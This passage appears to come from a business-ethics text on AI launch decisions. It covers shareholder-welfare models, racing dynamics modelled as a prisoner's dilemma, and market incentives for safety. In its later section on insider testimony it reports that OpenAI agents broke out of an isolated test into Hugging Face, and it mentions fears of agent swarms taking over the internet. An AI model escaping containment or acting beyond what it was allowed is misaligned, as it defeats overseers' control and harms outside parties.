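A decision can have serious ethical content and still be acceptable. Sandberg and Walsh (2026), in *Between Ethics and Economics*, observe that most people condemn someone who ruins a friend's life project but accept that one company may put another out of business. They agree with Freeman that ethics and economics are not entirely separate. But they think markets come with "moral leeway", meaning that ordinary moral principles apply less strictly there. Their reason is that competitive markets tend to make society more prosperous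 when the state and social responsibility keep them in check. On this view, the leeway depends on those checks, so an AI developer that faces few binding rules on testing has a weaker claim to it than a bakery that undercuts the bakery next door.

Sandberg and Walsh also criticise stakeholder theory for saying too little about how to weigh people's interests. Its definition of a stakeholder covers almost everyone, and it doesn't specify what a manager owes to each group. They note that Freeman acknowledges the problem and says the theory needs a "normative core", a more basic moral theory that supplies the missing content. So if the hospital is a stakeholder, the developer has to consider it, but stakeholder theory doesn't specify how much extra testing the developer owes it.

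A decision can have ethical content without being mainly ethical. When a company chooses a supplier of office chairs, nearly everything it needs to know concerns price and comfort, and the only ethical step may be a quick check on how the supplier treats its workers. But the time people spend on the ethical side of a decision is a poor measure of its importance. People at a launch meeting could spend two hours on pricing and one minute on a worrying test result, and the test result might still be what should decide the launch date.

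The argument also doesn't establish who should decide. Bringing up a child involves moral choices every day, and most people still leave nearly all of them to parents. Freeman and colleagues describe stakeholder theory as a theory for managers, who would still make the decisions but consider more people when making them. Someone who wants a regulator to control launches needs a separate argument.

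If the hospital asks about the three weeks of tests missing before release, "it was a business decision" doesn't answer the question. Whether the developer wronged the hospital depends on what the extra weeks were likely to find, how much damage the faults could do and whether the developer had other safeguards. Waiting also keeps customers exposed if they want the model to find weaknesses in their own networks. A product manager could weigh all of this and reasonably launch after three weeks, or she could find that she has no good answer for the hospital and delay the release.

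The choice of a dataset is similar. A developer that wants its model to give better medical answers might have to choose between licensing a set of textbooks and copying a much larger collection of posts from a patients' forum. The forum is cheaper and might teach the model more about how illness feels from day to day. But the people who wrote there about their diagnoses were talking to other patients, so it makes sense to ask whether the company may use their words, whether the model might repeat something private, and who benefits. The forum could still be the better choice if the patients agree and the developer can remove what identifies them. If the choice were between two licensed collections of weather records, equally accurate and fairly obtained, the same questions would be quick to answer and the company could buy the cheaper one.

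## An economic test: can the harm be undone apart from the profit?

A company can admit that its launch date raises ethical questions and still propose to launch when it would earn the most money, leaving its shareholders to use their profits to deal with any harm. Friedman gave managers and owners roughly these roles. Whether this works is partly an economic question, because a dividend only helps if the shareholders who receive it can still do something about the harm.

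Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, try to work out when shareholders can use their own money to undo the harm a company does. They agree with Friedman that managers should serve the owners, but point out that owners care about more than money. Someone who would spend $100 of her own to prevent $120 of pollution damage presumably wants a company she partly owns to do the same. Friedman could reply that the company should pay her the $100 and let her spend it on the environment.

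This reply works for charity, but less well for Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. A shareholder could donate her share of the profit to a gun-control campaign, but that may achieve less than Walmart not selling the magazines. Friedman's division of labour works only if individuals can undo what the company does, on the same scale. Hart and Zingales doubt that this is always possible, for example when a company drills for oil.

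They conclude that Friedman is right if the profit and the harm are separable, or if the law makes companies bear the full cost of the harm they do. They find neither condition very plausible for business in general.

### The clean-or-dirty model

In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. The dirty action earns more but does damage, measured in money, to people outside the company. The clean action does no damage. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0 she cares only about profit, and with a weight of 1 she minds a dollar of damage to a stranger as much as a dollar of lost profit. She prefers the clean action if

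λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage.

In the paper's example, the clean action earns $100, while the dirty one earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution damage. The dirty action earns $50 more, so a shareholder votes for the clean one if the weight she gives to the damage is above 50/60, or five sixths.

The weight affects a shareholder's choice only when the dirty action is more profitable but the damage exceeds the extra profit. If the clean action earned more, even a selfish shareholder would choose it. If the extra profit from the dirty action exceeded the damage, even a shareholder with a weight of 1 would choose the dirty action. Charity is a borderline case. A $1 million donation costs the company $1 million and does as much good as the shareholders could do with that money, so no shareholder with a weight below 1 wants the company to donate on her behalf.

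The harm from an AI launch can sometimes, but not always, be undone apart from the profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching a model four weeks early earns a developer an extra $100 million and causes $150 million of expected harm to outsiders, because intruders use the model to break into hospital networks. In one version, the developer can prevent all the harm by spending $40 million to repair those networks.

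| Choice | Extra profit | Harm to outsiders | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait four weeks | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Launch early, no repair | $100 million | $150 million | −$50 million |
| Launch early and repair | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |

If the repair is possible, launching early and paying for it is better than waiting, both for the company and overall. The decisions are then separable, so product managers can choose the launch date while someone else looks after the hospitals. This lets the company launch early without harming the hospitals, but doesn't guarantee that it will pay for the repair. A sole owner would spend $40 million to prevent $150 million of harm only if she gave a dollar of harm to others more than 40/150, or about 27%, of the weight she gave a dollar of her own. An owner who cared less than that would launch early and keep the money.

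The repair also has to cost less than the extra profit. A $120 million repair would still cost less than the harm, but launching early and paying for it would leave the company $20 million worse off than waiting. And if the hospitals need four weeks to install the repair, the company can't both protect them and launch early, however much it spends.

If no repair is possible, a sole owner whose weight is above 100/150, or two thirds, prefers to wait. An owner with a weight of one half would launch. If a court could make the developer pay for all the harm, the early launch would lose $50 million and even a selfish owner would wait, which is why Friedman's argument would hold under a good liability law.

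The two-thirds figure depends on an assumption that Hart and Zingales later changed. In their 2017 model, a shareholder with 1% of the company feels responsible for 1% of the harm. She compares $1 million of lost profit with $1.5 million of harm, so her threshold is the same as a sole owner's. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), she counts the decision's whole effect on other people, including the other shareholders. If the company waits, she loses $1 million, her fellow owners lose $99 million, and the hospitals avoid $150 million of harm. Everyone else gains a net $51 million, so she votes to wait if the weight she gives their welfare is above 1/51, or about 2%. With three equal owners, the threshold would be 40%.

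An owner with a weight of 10% and a 1% stake votes to launch under the first assumption and to wait under the second. As stakes get smaller, the second assumption implies that anyone who cares about outsiders at all will vote for whatever is best overall. People do seem to care more about strangers when they have little to lose, but it isn't obvious that a small shareholder thinks about all the harm a company does rather than her small part in it.

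### Amoral drift, and voting as a remedy

Even if most owners would prefer to wait, the company may not wait. Hart and Zingales assume that people take harm into account only when they feel responsible for it. Someone who drops litter by mistake may pick it up, then walk past litter that a stranger dropped. Similarly, a person might vote against selling tobacco to children yet be willing to own tobacco shares. Hart and Zingales cite a study in which 10% to 25% of households didn't answer the door when they knew the visitor might be a fundraiser, which suggests that people avoid situations where they would have to make this kind of choice.

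A takeover bidder can take advantage of this. Suppose investors value the developer at $1 billion because they expect it to wait, and would value it at $1.1 billion if it launched early. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price equivalent to $1.05 billion for the whole company. He announces that if he gets a majority, he will launch early and force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price.

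A shareholder who would have voted to wait still has reason to sell. If the bid fails, she has sold at the higher price and can buy her shares back at the lower one. If it succeeds, she has avoided being forced out. Her few shares almost certainly won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so she hardly feels responsible for the early launch. Since the other small shareholders are in the same position, the bidder gets the company and makes $50 million.

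A buyer who wanted to delay the launch would lose $100 million, because they would have to pay $1.1 billion for a company that would then be worth $1 billion. Even investors who wanted the delay would prefer someone else to take that loss. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency amoral drift, meaning that publicly traded companies come to put little weight on the harm they do to outsiders.

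Hart and Zingales also explain why this drift may be weaker than it once was. Delaware courts have made it difficult for a bidder to offer the last shareholders much less than the first ones. Many companies also have "poison pills", defences that in effect force a bidder to hold a shareholder vote. But some drift may remain because directors think they have a legal duty to maximise share value. Martin Shkreli, then chief executive of the drug company Turing, cited such a duty after raising the price of a medicine fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong about the law and could have kept the price down without fear of a lawsuit. Miller (2025), in *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics*, describes the duty differently, saying that the dominant view, enshrined in Delaware law, is that directors should manage a company for its shareholders' financial benefit.

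At AI companies, the pressure may come instead from employees and suppliers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders but gave valuable shares to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. Both groups want profit as much as any investor does, and the company can't run without them. When the chapter appeared, both AI companies were private and didn't have the many small shareholders of the takeover example.

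Hart and Zingales's preferred remedy is to let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. In the launch example, under the 2017 model, the company waits if the median shareholder gives harm a weight above two thirds. Unlike a takeover, a vote doesn't favour profit. If most owners care mainly about money, they can vote for the company to pursue profit, as Friedman wanted. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* (2017) adds that a vote addresses Friedman's worry about managers who pursue their own causes, because the owners have agreed to the social aim.

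A vote on every launch would be slow and would reveal the company's plans to rivals. Owners could vote on a general rule instead. Hart and Zingales imagine an investment fund that supports any proposal to cut carbon emissions for up to $100 a ton. An AI company's owners could instruct it to delay a launch whenever each dollar of lost profit prevents at least $1.50 of expected harm, a condition the example just meets. Under the US rules they describe, however, such votes don't bind managers, and companies have kept proposals off the ballot by arguing that they concern "ordinary business", which a company could easily argue about a launch date.

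### Which AI decisions pass the test

Hart and Zingales later suggested sorting decisions by whether the company can do something that its shareholders can't easily do or undo themselves.

Cash donations are the easiest case. If an AI company wants to give $10 million to a university, it can instead pay the money to its shareholders and let them decide whether to donate it. But shareholders can't use their dividends to provide help that only the company can give, such as early access to an unreleased model so that hospitals can find weaknesses in their own networks.

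The price of a model usually passes this test as well. If a subscription is too expensive for students, a charity can pay for it, and the company can lower the price next month. Hart and Zingales make an exception for companies with market power, such as the only producer of a scarce vaccine, because such a company's price determines who goes without. When several developers sell similar models, a customer who finds one too expensive can go to another. But if only one model could find a certain kind of fault in hospital software, its price, like the vaccine's, could determine who goes without.

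Whether a release date passes the test depends on the harm. Suppose a developer launches a model early, keeps it on its own servers, and learns that it makes mistakes in people's tax returns. The developer can correct the model and pay the penalties, leaving most of the affected customers about as well off as before. But if the model helps an intruder shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, no payment can undo the harm. Even where money could make up for the harm, the hospital may never learn which model the intruder used, so it won't know whom to ask.

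Publishing a model's weights fails this test more clearly, at least when the model has dangerous capabilities. The company can take down its own download page, but neither it nor its shareholders can delete the copies other people have made or force those people to install a safer version. The company benefits when many people build on its model, but the copies they use also create the risk. A cautious company can therefore start by offering the model only on its own servers, since it can publish the weights later but can't take them back. This hardly matters for a small model that can do little damage.

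Harm from private data becomes harder to undo as development proceeds. Before training, the developer can remove a patient's messages from the dataset at little cost. After training, a filter may stop the model from repeating her name, but the surest way to remove the messages' influence is to retrain without them, which is very expensive for a leading model. If the model has already revealed her diagnosis to a stranger, neither a filter nor retraining can undo the disclosure. So a developer that wants to keep its data decisions separate from its ethical ones should check the data before training.

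Political pressure also fails the test. In 2015 Angie's List cancelled a $40 million expansion in Indianapolis to protest a state law, which legislators later amended. Its shareholders couldn't have made the same threat individually. An AI company that lobbies against a testing requirement has a similar advantage, and a shareholder who disagrees can't offset its influence by writing to her representative.

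### Objections to leaving it to the owners

The test identifies harms that nobody can repair later. A company that knows about them can no longer say that its owners will deal with the consequences. The voting remedy is a less convincing account of what the company ought to do.

If the early launch instead causes $90 million of harm that nobody can repair, the extra profit is still $100 million, so even an owner with a weight of 1 votes to launch. Society is $10 million better off, but the hospitals have lost $90 million and the company hasn't paid them anything. The model compares the total gain with the total loss, but doesn't cover whether the company is entitled to impose that loss on someone who never agreed to it.

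How much the owners care can also change while the risk stays the same. Under the 2017 model, the company waits if the middle shareholder's weight is 70% on Monday. If some shareholders sell to people who care less, and the middle shareholder's weight falls to 60% on Tuesday, the company launches. The hospitals are in as much danger as they were on Monday, so it would be strange if the launch had become permissible overnight. Hart and Zingales could answer that they are describing what managers owe to owners, not everything that anyone owes to the hospitals. That is a fair defence of their theory, but it means a company can't settle the ethical question by holding a vote.

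The philosopher Mejia (2021) develops this criticism using one of their own examples, in which a tobacco company asks its investors whether it should sell to children. He thinks the company shouldn't ask, because it would be wrong for the shareholders to sell tobacco to children themselves, and an agent may not do for someone what that person may not do herself. Managers should therefore satisfy only shareholders' ethically permissible preferences. Limiting them to legal preferences isn't enough, because companies can lobby to block reforms, and because the law permits many wrongs that would be costly to punish. His example is a social media company that spreads false and upsetting posts because they hold people's attention.

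Mejia still leaves some decisions to the owners. When reasonable people disagree about a moral question, as they do about abortion, and the company can't separate that question from its business, he would have managers defer to shareholders. In other cases the board has to judge what is permissible, with advice from committees that include outsiders and have real power. His view implies that the owners can't authorise a launch that creates a risk they would have no right to impose themselves. This seems right, but it doesn't tell the board how much risk is too much. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to harm other people, as Mejia says, but nearly every launch creates some risk of harm, and people who agree on the principle can still disagree about four weeks of tests.

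Mejia and Bonaldi (2025), in *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, extend the criticism to many assumptions that Hart and Zingales share with other scholars of law and economics. They also set out principles that they think any shareholder-centred theory must satisfy to be ethically legitimate. Their criticism therefore goes beyond the tobacco poll to the practice of treating owners' preferences as the starting point for what a company should do.

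Another objection is that the hospitals have no vote. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Broader Corporate Purpose Requires Sharing Corporate Power* (2024) argues that putting shareholders first gives control to one group and leaves the others "to fend for themselves as outsiders". Those others are employees, suppliers, creditors and customers, who at least have contracts with the company, while a hospital that never bought the model has none.

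In Hart and Zingales's second model, small shareholders who care even slightly about the hospitals will vote to protect them, which is a partial reply. But most people own shares through funds, and the funds usually do the voting. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, said in 2016, "We only have one responsibility as investors: to maximize return." If a fund votes for profit, its investors' concern for the hospitals doesn't protect them. At the leading AI companies, shareholders may not make the final decision anyway. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in an abstract posted on LexBlog, criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for letting self-appointed individuals decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice for the mission.

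The hospitals' protection also depends on the estimate of harm. If the true figure is $450 million instead of $150 million, a sole owner's threshold falls from two thirds to about 22%. If it is $50 million, no owner in the model wants to wait. Owners with the same values could therefore vote either way depending on which figure they saw, and that figure would probably come from the company's own staff. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* argues that neither managers nor shareholders would have the information and incentives to pursue these wider aims. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter raises a similar problem with linking employees' pay to safety: AI safety is hard to measure, whoever measures it gains a lot of influence over the result, and some harms may not appear for years.

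The model treats a guaranteed harm of $150 million the same as a 1% chance of a $15 billion disaster, because the expected harm is $150 million in both cases. A developer could set aside money for the first and repair the damage as it occurred, but the second might bankrupt it before it had paid most of the victims. A company's ability to afford repairs for the average harm is therefore poor evidence that it could repair the harm that actually happens.

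## Whether profit supports safety or competition undermines it

Owners who wouldn't pay to protect strangers might still pay for safety if it were profitable. The most profitable launch date would then usually be a safe one too, so it would matter much less whether a manager thought of the choice as commercial or ethical. People who run AI companies often claim that commerce can work this way. Their critics reply that competition makes even well-meaning leaders take less care than they would like.

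### How commerce could pay for safety

The simplest reason to think profit supports safety is that customers want products that work. If a bank uses a model to answer letters and the model invents a fee, the bank has to apologise, refund the money and perhaps explain itself to a regulator. It will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, and it can leave a supplier whose model makes too many. The supplier therefore has a financial reason to find the mistakes before the bank does.

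Revenue also pays for safety research, which needs computing power, engineers and access to the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. On this view, a company has to be near the front of the field to do the most useful safety research, and it needs customers to stay there. But revenue also pays for more powerful models, which make safety harder. If a developer always spends a tenth of its research budget on safety and the rest on capabilities, doubling the budget doubles spending on both.

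OpenAI has long relied on iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and correcting the faults that use reveals. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued that releasing weaker systems first helps it avoid having only one chance to get a powerful one right, and that gradual change gives the public and governments time to adapt. Wide release can also reveal faults that testing misses. A thousand testers might never ask a model about a certain pair of medicines, while among a hundred million users somebody will ask on the first day. The method works well when a fault appears quickly, does little damage the first time and is easy to correct, but badly when a fault stays hidden until it causes terrible harm.

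In *Acceleration AI Ethics* (2022), the philosopher James Brusseau contrasts Stability AI, which let anyone download its image generator, with OpenAI, which released its own more cautiously. He answers the complaint that ethics slows innovation by describing an ethics that would speed it up. In this approach, uncertainty about a new system is encouraging, innovation is valuable for its own sake, and more AI is used to solve the problems that AI causes. Rules come from many developers and users instead of one authority, and ethicists work inside the development team.

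Like Freeman, Brusseau wants ethics inside the business, so he isn't defending the separation thesis, but he expects ethics to favour going ahead more often. His expectation depends largely on whether innovation is valuable for its own sake. Someone who values innovation only for what it does for people still has to ask whether a particular launch helps them. The idea that more AI will solve AI's problems also depends on timing. If a model makes convincing fake photographs of someone, another company may build a good detector a year later, but by then the person may have lost her job.

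Anthropic's leaders claim that one careful company can also improve the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract the same staff. Anthropic also publishes reports on risk to help society oversee the industry. Amodei says the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

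The mechanism that works through hiring is the most specific. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, because developers compete hard for researchers. But he is describing his own company's influence, and a rival can show interest by announcing a similar practice without carrying it out. Before accepting a job, a candidate can read the rival's safety framework but can't easily find out whether staff there had enough time to carry out the tests.

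Amodei also acknowledges that although a leading company has more influence over the others, its lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this harm outweighs the benefit. He argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better standards, and he considers even the best current standards badly inadequate. If Anthropic's example persuades a rival to add two weeks of tests, but its lead persuades the same rival to finish a model six months sooner, the tests may not make up for the six months that safety researchers lose.

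### The race as a game

Game theory helps explain how companies could take too little care even if they would all prefer to take more. Suppose two developers are about to launch similar models, and each can either complete its tests or cut them short. The invented figures below are their profits in millions of dollars.

| | B completes its tests | B cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A completes its tests** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
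| **A cuts its tests** | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Two AI companies, A and B, might each have to choose between completing their safety tests and cutting them. If B completes its tests, A earns $60 million by completing its own and $80 million by cutting them, because it launches first and takes customers. If B cuts its tests, A earns $20 million by completing its own and $40 million by cutting them. A therefore earns more by cutting its tests, whatever B does. B faces the same figures, so both cut their tests and earn $40 million each. They would have earned $60 million each if both had completed their tests, perhaps because faulty models put customers off AI in general. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and managers can end up in it without being reckless if they expect to lose customers by being careful.

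*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argues that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and looks for ways to make cooperation easier. In terms of the table, cooperation is easier if each company earns more than $60 million when both are careful, or if a company earns more than $20 million when only it is careful. It is also easier if a company earns less than $80 million when only its rival is careful, or if each earns less than $40 million when both are careless. It also helps if each company trusts the other to be careful.

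Trust alone doesn't help with the original figures, because if A were certain that B would complete its tests, A would earn the most by cutting its own. But suppose customers and recruits avoid a company that takes less care than its rival, so that it earns $50 million instead of $80 million. Each developer then earns the most by matching the other, whether that means completing its tests or cutting them. Trust now matters a lot, and so does any way for the companies to check on each other. Amodei's race to the top could work here, because a good example makes carelessness more expensive for rivals. A penalty would work more reliably. With the original figures, a $30 million court fine for cutting tests would make completing them more profitable, even if the rival cut its own and accepted the fine.

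In other models, developers can choose how much care to take rather than having only two options. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first, each of which can trade some safety for speed. The danger rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about each other's capabilities. AI companies watch each other closely. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI tried its latest model on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved it. Trying to solve a mathematics problem is different from cutting safety tests, but the episode suggests how quickly news about a rival can change a company's plans.

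The table covers only the two companies. If cutting the tests earned each of them $70 million, both would prefer to cut them and would have no dilemma to solve. But the hospital that bought neither model would still face a higher risk of a break-in. Cooperation between developers can therefore stop a race they regret, but it doesn't make them pay for harm to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes both problems and adds that developers know more about their models than customers or governments do, which makes it harder for anyone else to correct them.

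The rewards for speed are large. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. The leading developers have to profit from their investment while keeping customers from switching to models that anyone can download, which can be cheaper to run. Mills also reports the opposite view, held by President Trump among others, that companies will make their products safe because they could face civil or criminal liability. In the table, liability works like the $30 million fine, but only if the victim can identify the company responsible, which the hospital may be unable to do.

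### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides an AI model to several competing firms. The example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation.

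The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own version.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, which determines their prices and profits.

Everyone tries to maximise profit and anticipates the later steps. The agencies bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or regulatory penalties. In the main version of the model, the provider bears none of these losses, so it cares about safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer AI model.

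Tsoy measures spending on safety by the amount of data used in safety training. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β.

In this formula, k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's, with an allowance for how safe the model was to begin with. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with travel bookings than the agency's own data does. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, b measures the accident costs that more data can reduce, and β measures how fast data reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the effective data halves those accident costs. The first improvements save the most, so each agency adds its own data until another improvement would cost more than it saves. If the provider adds more data, the agency adds correspondingly less, and if the provider adds enough, the agency adds none.

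An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take bookings from its competitors. The agency counts those bookings as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains much less because most of them have only moved from one agency to another. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

More competitors don't necessarily make a market safer. The table below applies Tsoy's formulas to an invented case in which β is 1 and the agencies' services are halfway between unrelated and identical. It assumes that the agencies still do some safety training of their own and that market size and costs stay the same. The figures are levels of effective safety data, with the most profitable level for a two-agency industry set at 100.

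| Number of agencies | Level with the highest industry profit | Level the agencies choose | Level with the highest market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 115 | 132 |
| 5 | 63 | 95 | 99 |
| 8 | 45 | 83 | 82 |

The agencies always choose a higher level than the industry would want. But the level falls from 115 to 83 as their number grows from two to eight, because each agency sells less and has less to gain from lower costs. With two or five agencies, the level is too low even by the standard of market welfare, which is industry profit plus what consumers gain from the service and doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. With eight agencies, the level is slightly too high by that standard.

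The provider may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the value its spending creates. Suppose a $10 million improvement would be worth $2 million to each of eight agencies, or $16 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider half of that value, its fees rise by only $8 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the missing $2 million, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much to spend. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The provider doesn't always spend too little, because an improvement helps all of its customers and so becomes more attractive as their number grows. It also spends more on safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token, since charges per token make agencies use the model less.

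A regulator could require a minimum level of safety from the agencies, which has an effect only if it exceeds what they already do. In that case they do more, and the provider does at least as much as before. The regulator could instead set a minimum for the provider. If the agencies still add their own training, a modest minimum leaves the final level of safety unchanged but makes it cheaper to reach, because the provider does once what each agency would otherwise do separately. A stricter minimum raises the final level. Too strict a rule for either the agencies or the provider could make agencies stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents also increase spending on safety but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at the government's expense. In an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't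 find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining.

These results assume perfect enforcement, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. In the main model, only one company provides AI and the competition is between firms that use it, so the results don't contradict the prisoner's dilemma between developers. The travel agencies compete to avoid accidents because they bear the cost, whereas the developers compete to launch first, and much of the cost of a missed fault may fall on the hospital.

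### What people inside the companies report

Both models simplify, so testimony from people who work in the industry is useful, though some of it is several years old. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports the complaint Jan Leike made about OpenAI's priorities when he resigned as its head of alignment in 2024.

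David Robinson made a similar complaint in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, after resigning from OpenAI. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its safety framework and overseen safety reports for twelve launches. He wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his claim that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. Aviation has also learned much from accidents, but regulators must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers.

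An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company had paused some training that autumn, which supports the reply. But a company could pause after every failure and still fail regularly, as Robinson predicts.

One of the failures he cites doesn't fully fit his argument. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. This could have happened without OpenAI releasing anything, so it is better evidence of poor containment than of the dangers of releasing products in steps. It does undermine one assumption behind iterative deployment, that the developer decides when its model first affects outsiders.

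Current employees have also spoken out, some of them against their financial interests. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times. In July, employees of AI companies published a joint letter, which Amodei's September essay links to from the words "pacing the frontier". People who would lose money by slowing down have less reason to exaggerate the danger. But we can't infer from their worry how many weeks of tests competition has removed, and sincere employees can still be wrong about the odds.

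Amodei, who runs one of the competing companies, wrote in September that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack made him fear a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Consistent with the payoff table, he argued that if companies slowed down together, they would gain time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. He also warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. An agreement between competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety.

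Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of rival OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic. Elon Musk, another rival, also agreed, but thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research. Withholding them would reduce the danger of customers misusing a model, but not the danger of a model escaping during a test.

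Others doubted that Amodei was the right person to make the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was winning it. A leader can benefit from a slowdown that keeps everyone in place. Hindustan Times also reports that some sceptics thought the companies had financial reasons to delay their share offerings. These suspicions are reasonable, but Amodei could still be right about the race.

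In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier company. One would expect this difference if competition limits how cautious a company can be, because a company that waits falls behind unless its rivals must wait too. There may be a more innocent explanation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, and a company might sensibly start an experiment with a short wait. He also argued that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that refuses to take part could endanger the public.

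Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't mind the delay. But one morning of trading is weak evidence of how they would react to years of delay, especially since the same announcement included proposals that would slow down Anthropic's rivals.

A law that bound every American developer would still leave competition between countries, in which governments face the same payoffs as the companies in the payoff table. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook". Some American legislators want to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei considers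 a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would develop the technology first.

### Which harms customers can punish

Customers can punish a company for a harm if they notice it, know which product caused it, care about it and can switch to a competitor. A bank whose model invents a fee meets all four conditions, as does a business whose model keeps breaking down or a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice. Competition probably makes products better in these respects, and even a manager who thinks only about sales will want to fix these problems.

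Customers would find it harder to punish a leak of their confidential documents. They might not find out for months, and by then it could be difficult to tell whether the model, their own software or an employee was at fault. A large bank can ask for proof of good security before it signs a contract, but individuals usually can't, even when they type their medical history into a chatbot.

If a model helps an intruder break into a hospital, customers have even less reason to punish the developer. The intruder may be a customer himself, and the model did what he wanted. Other customers haven't lost anything. The hospital was harmed, but it isn't a customer, so it can't take its business elsewhere. Customers might leave out of conscience, as some people avoid clothes made in dangerous factories, but only if the harm becomes public.

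Harm during testing doesn't involve customers. Hindustan Times reports that nobody noticed the Hugging Face attack at first, and that many of the details took more than a month to become public. A customer comparing two models in July could hardly have taken the attack into account.

Rare disasters are the hardest for a market to deal with, because careless and careful companies have the same record for a long time. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. The careless developer has about a 90% chance of going five years without causing one, compared with 99% for the careful developer. Customers who judge by past disasters will probably see no difference between them, and will buy from the careless developer if it is cheaper and faster.

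Competition can then work against safety, because money spent on preventing these harms can't be spent on improvements that customers notice. A product manager with $10 million left could spend it on reducing the number of invented fees, which the bank will appreciate within weeks, or on finding out whether the model helps intruders, which none of her customers has requested.

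## What people do when a choice is presented as a business decision

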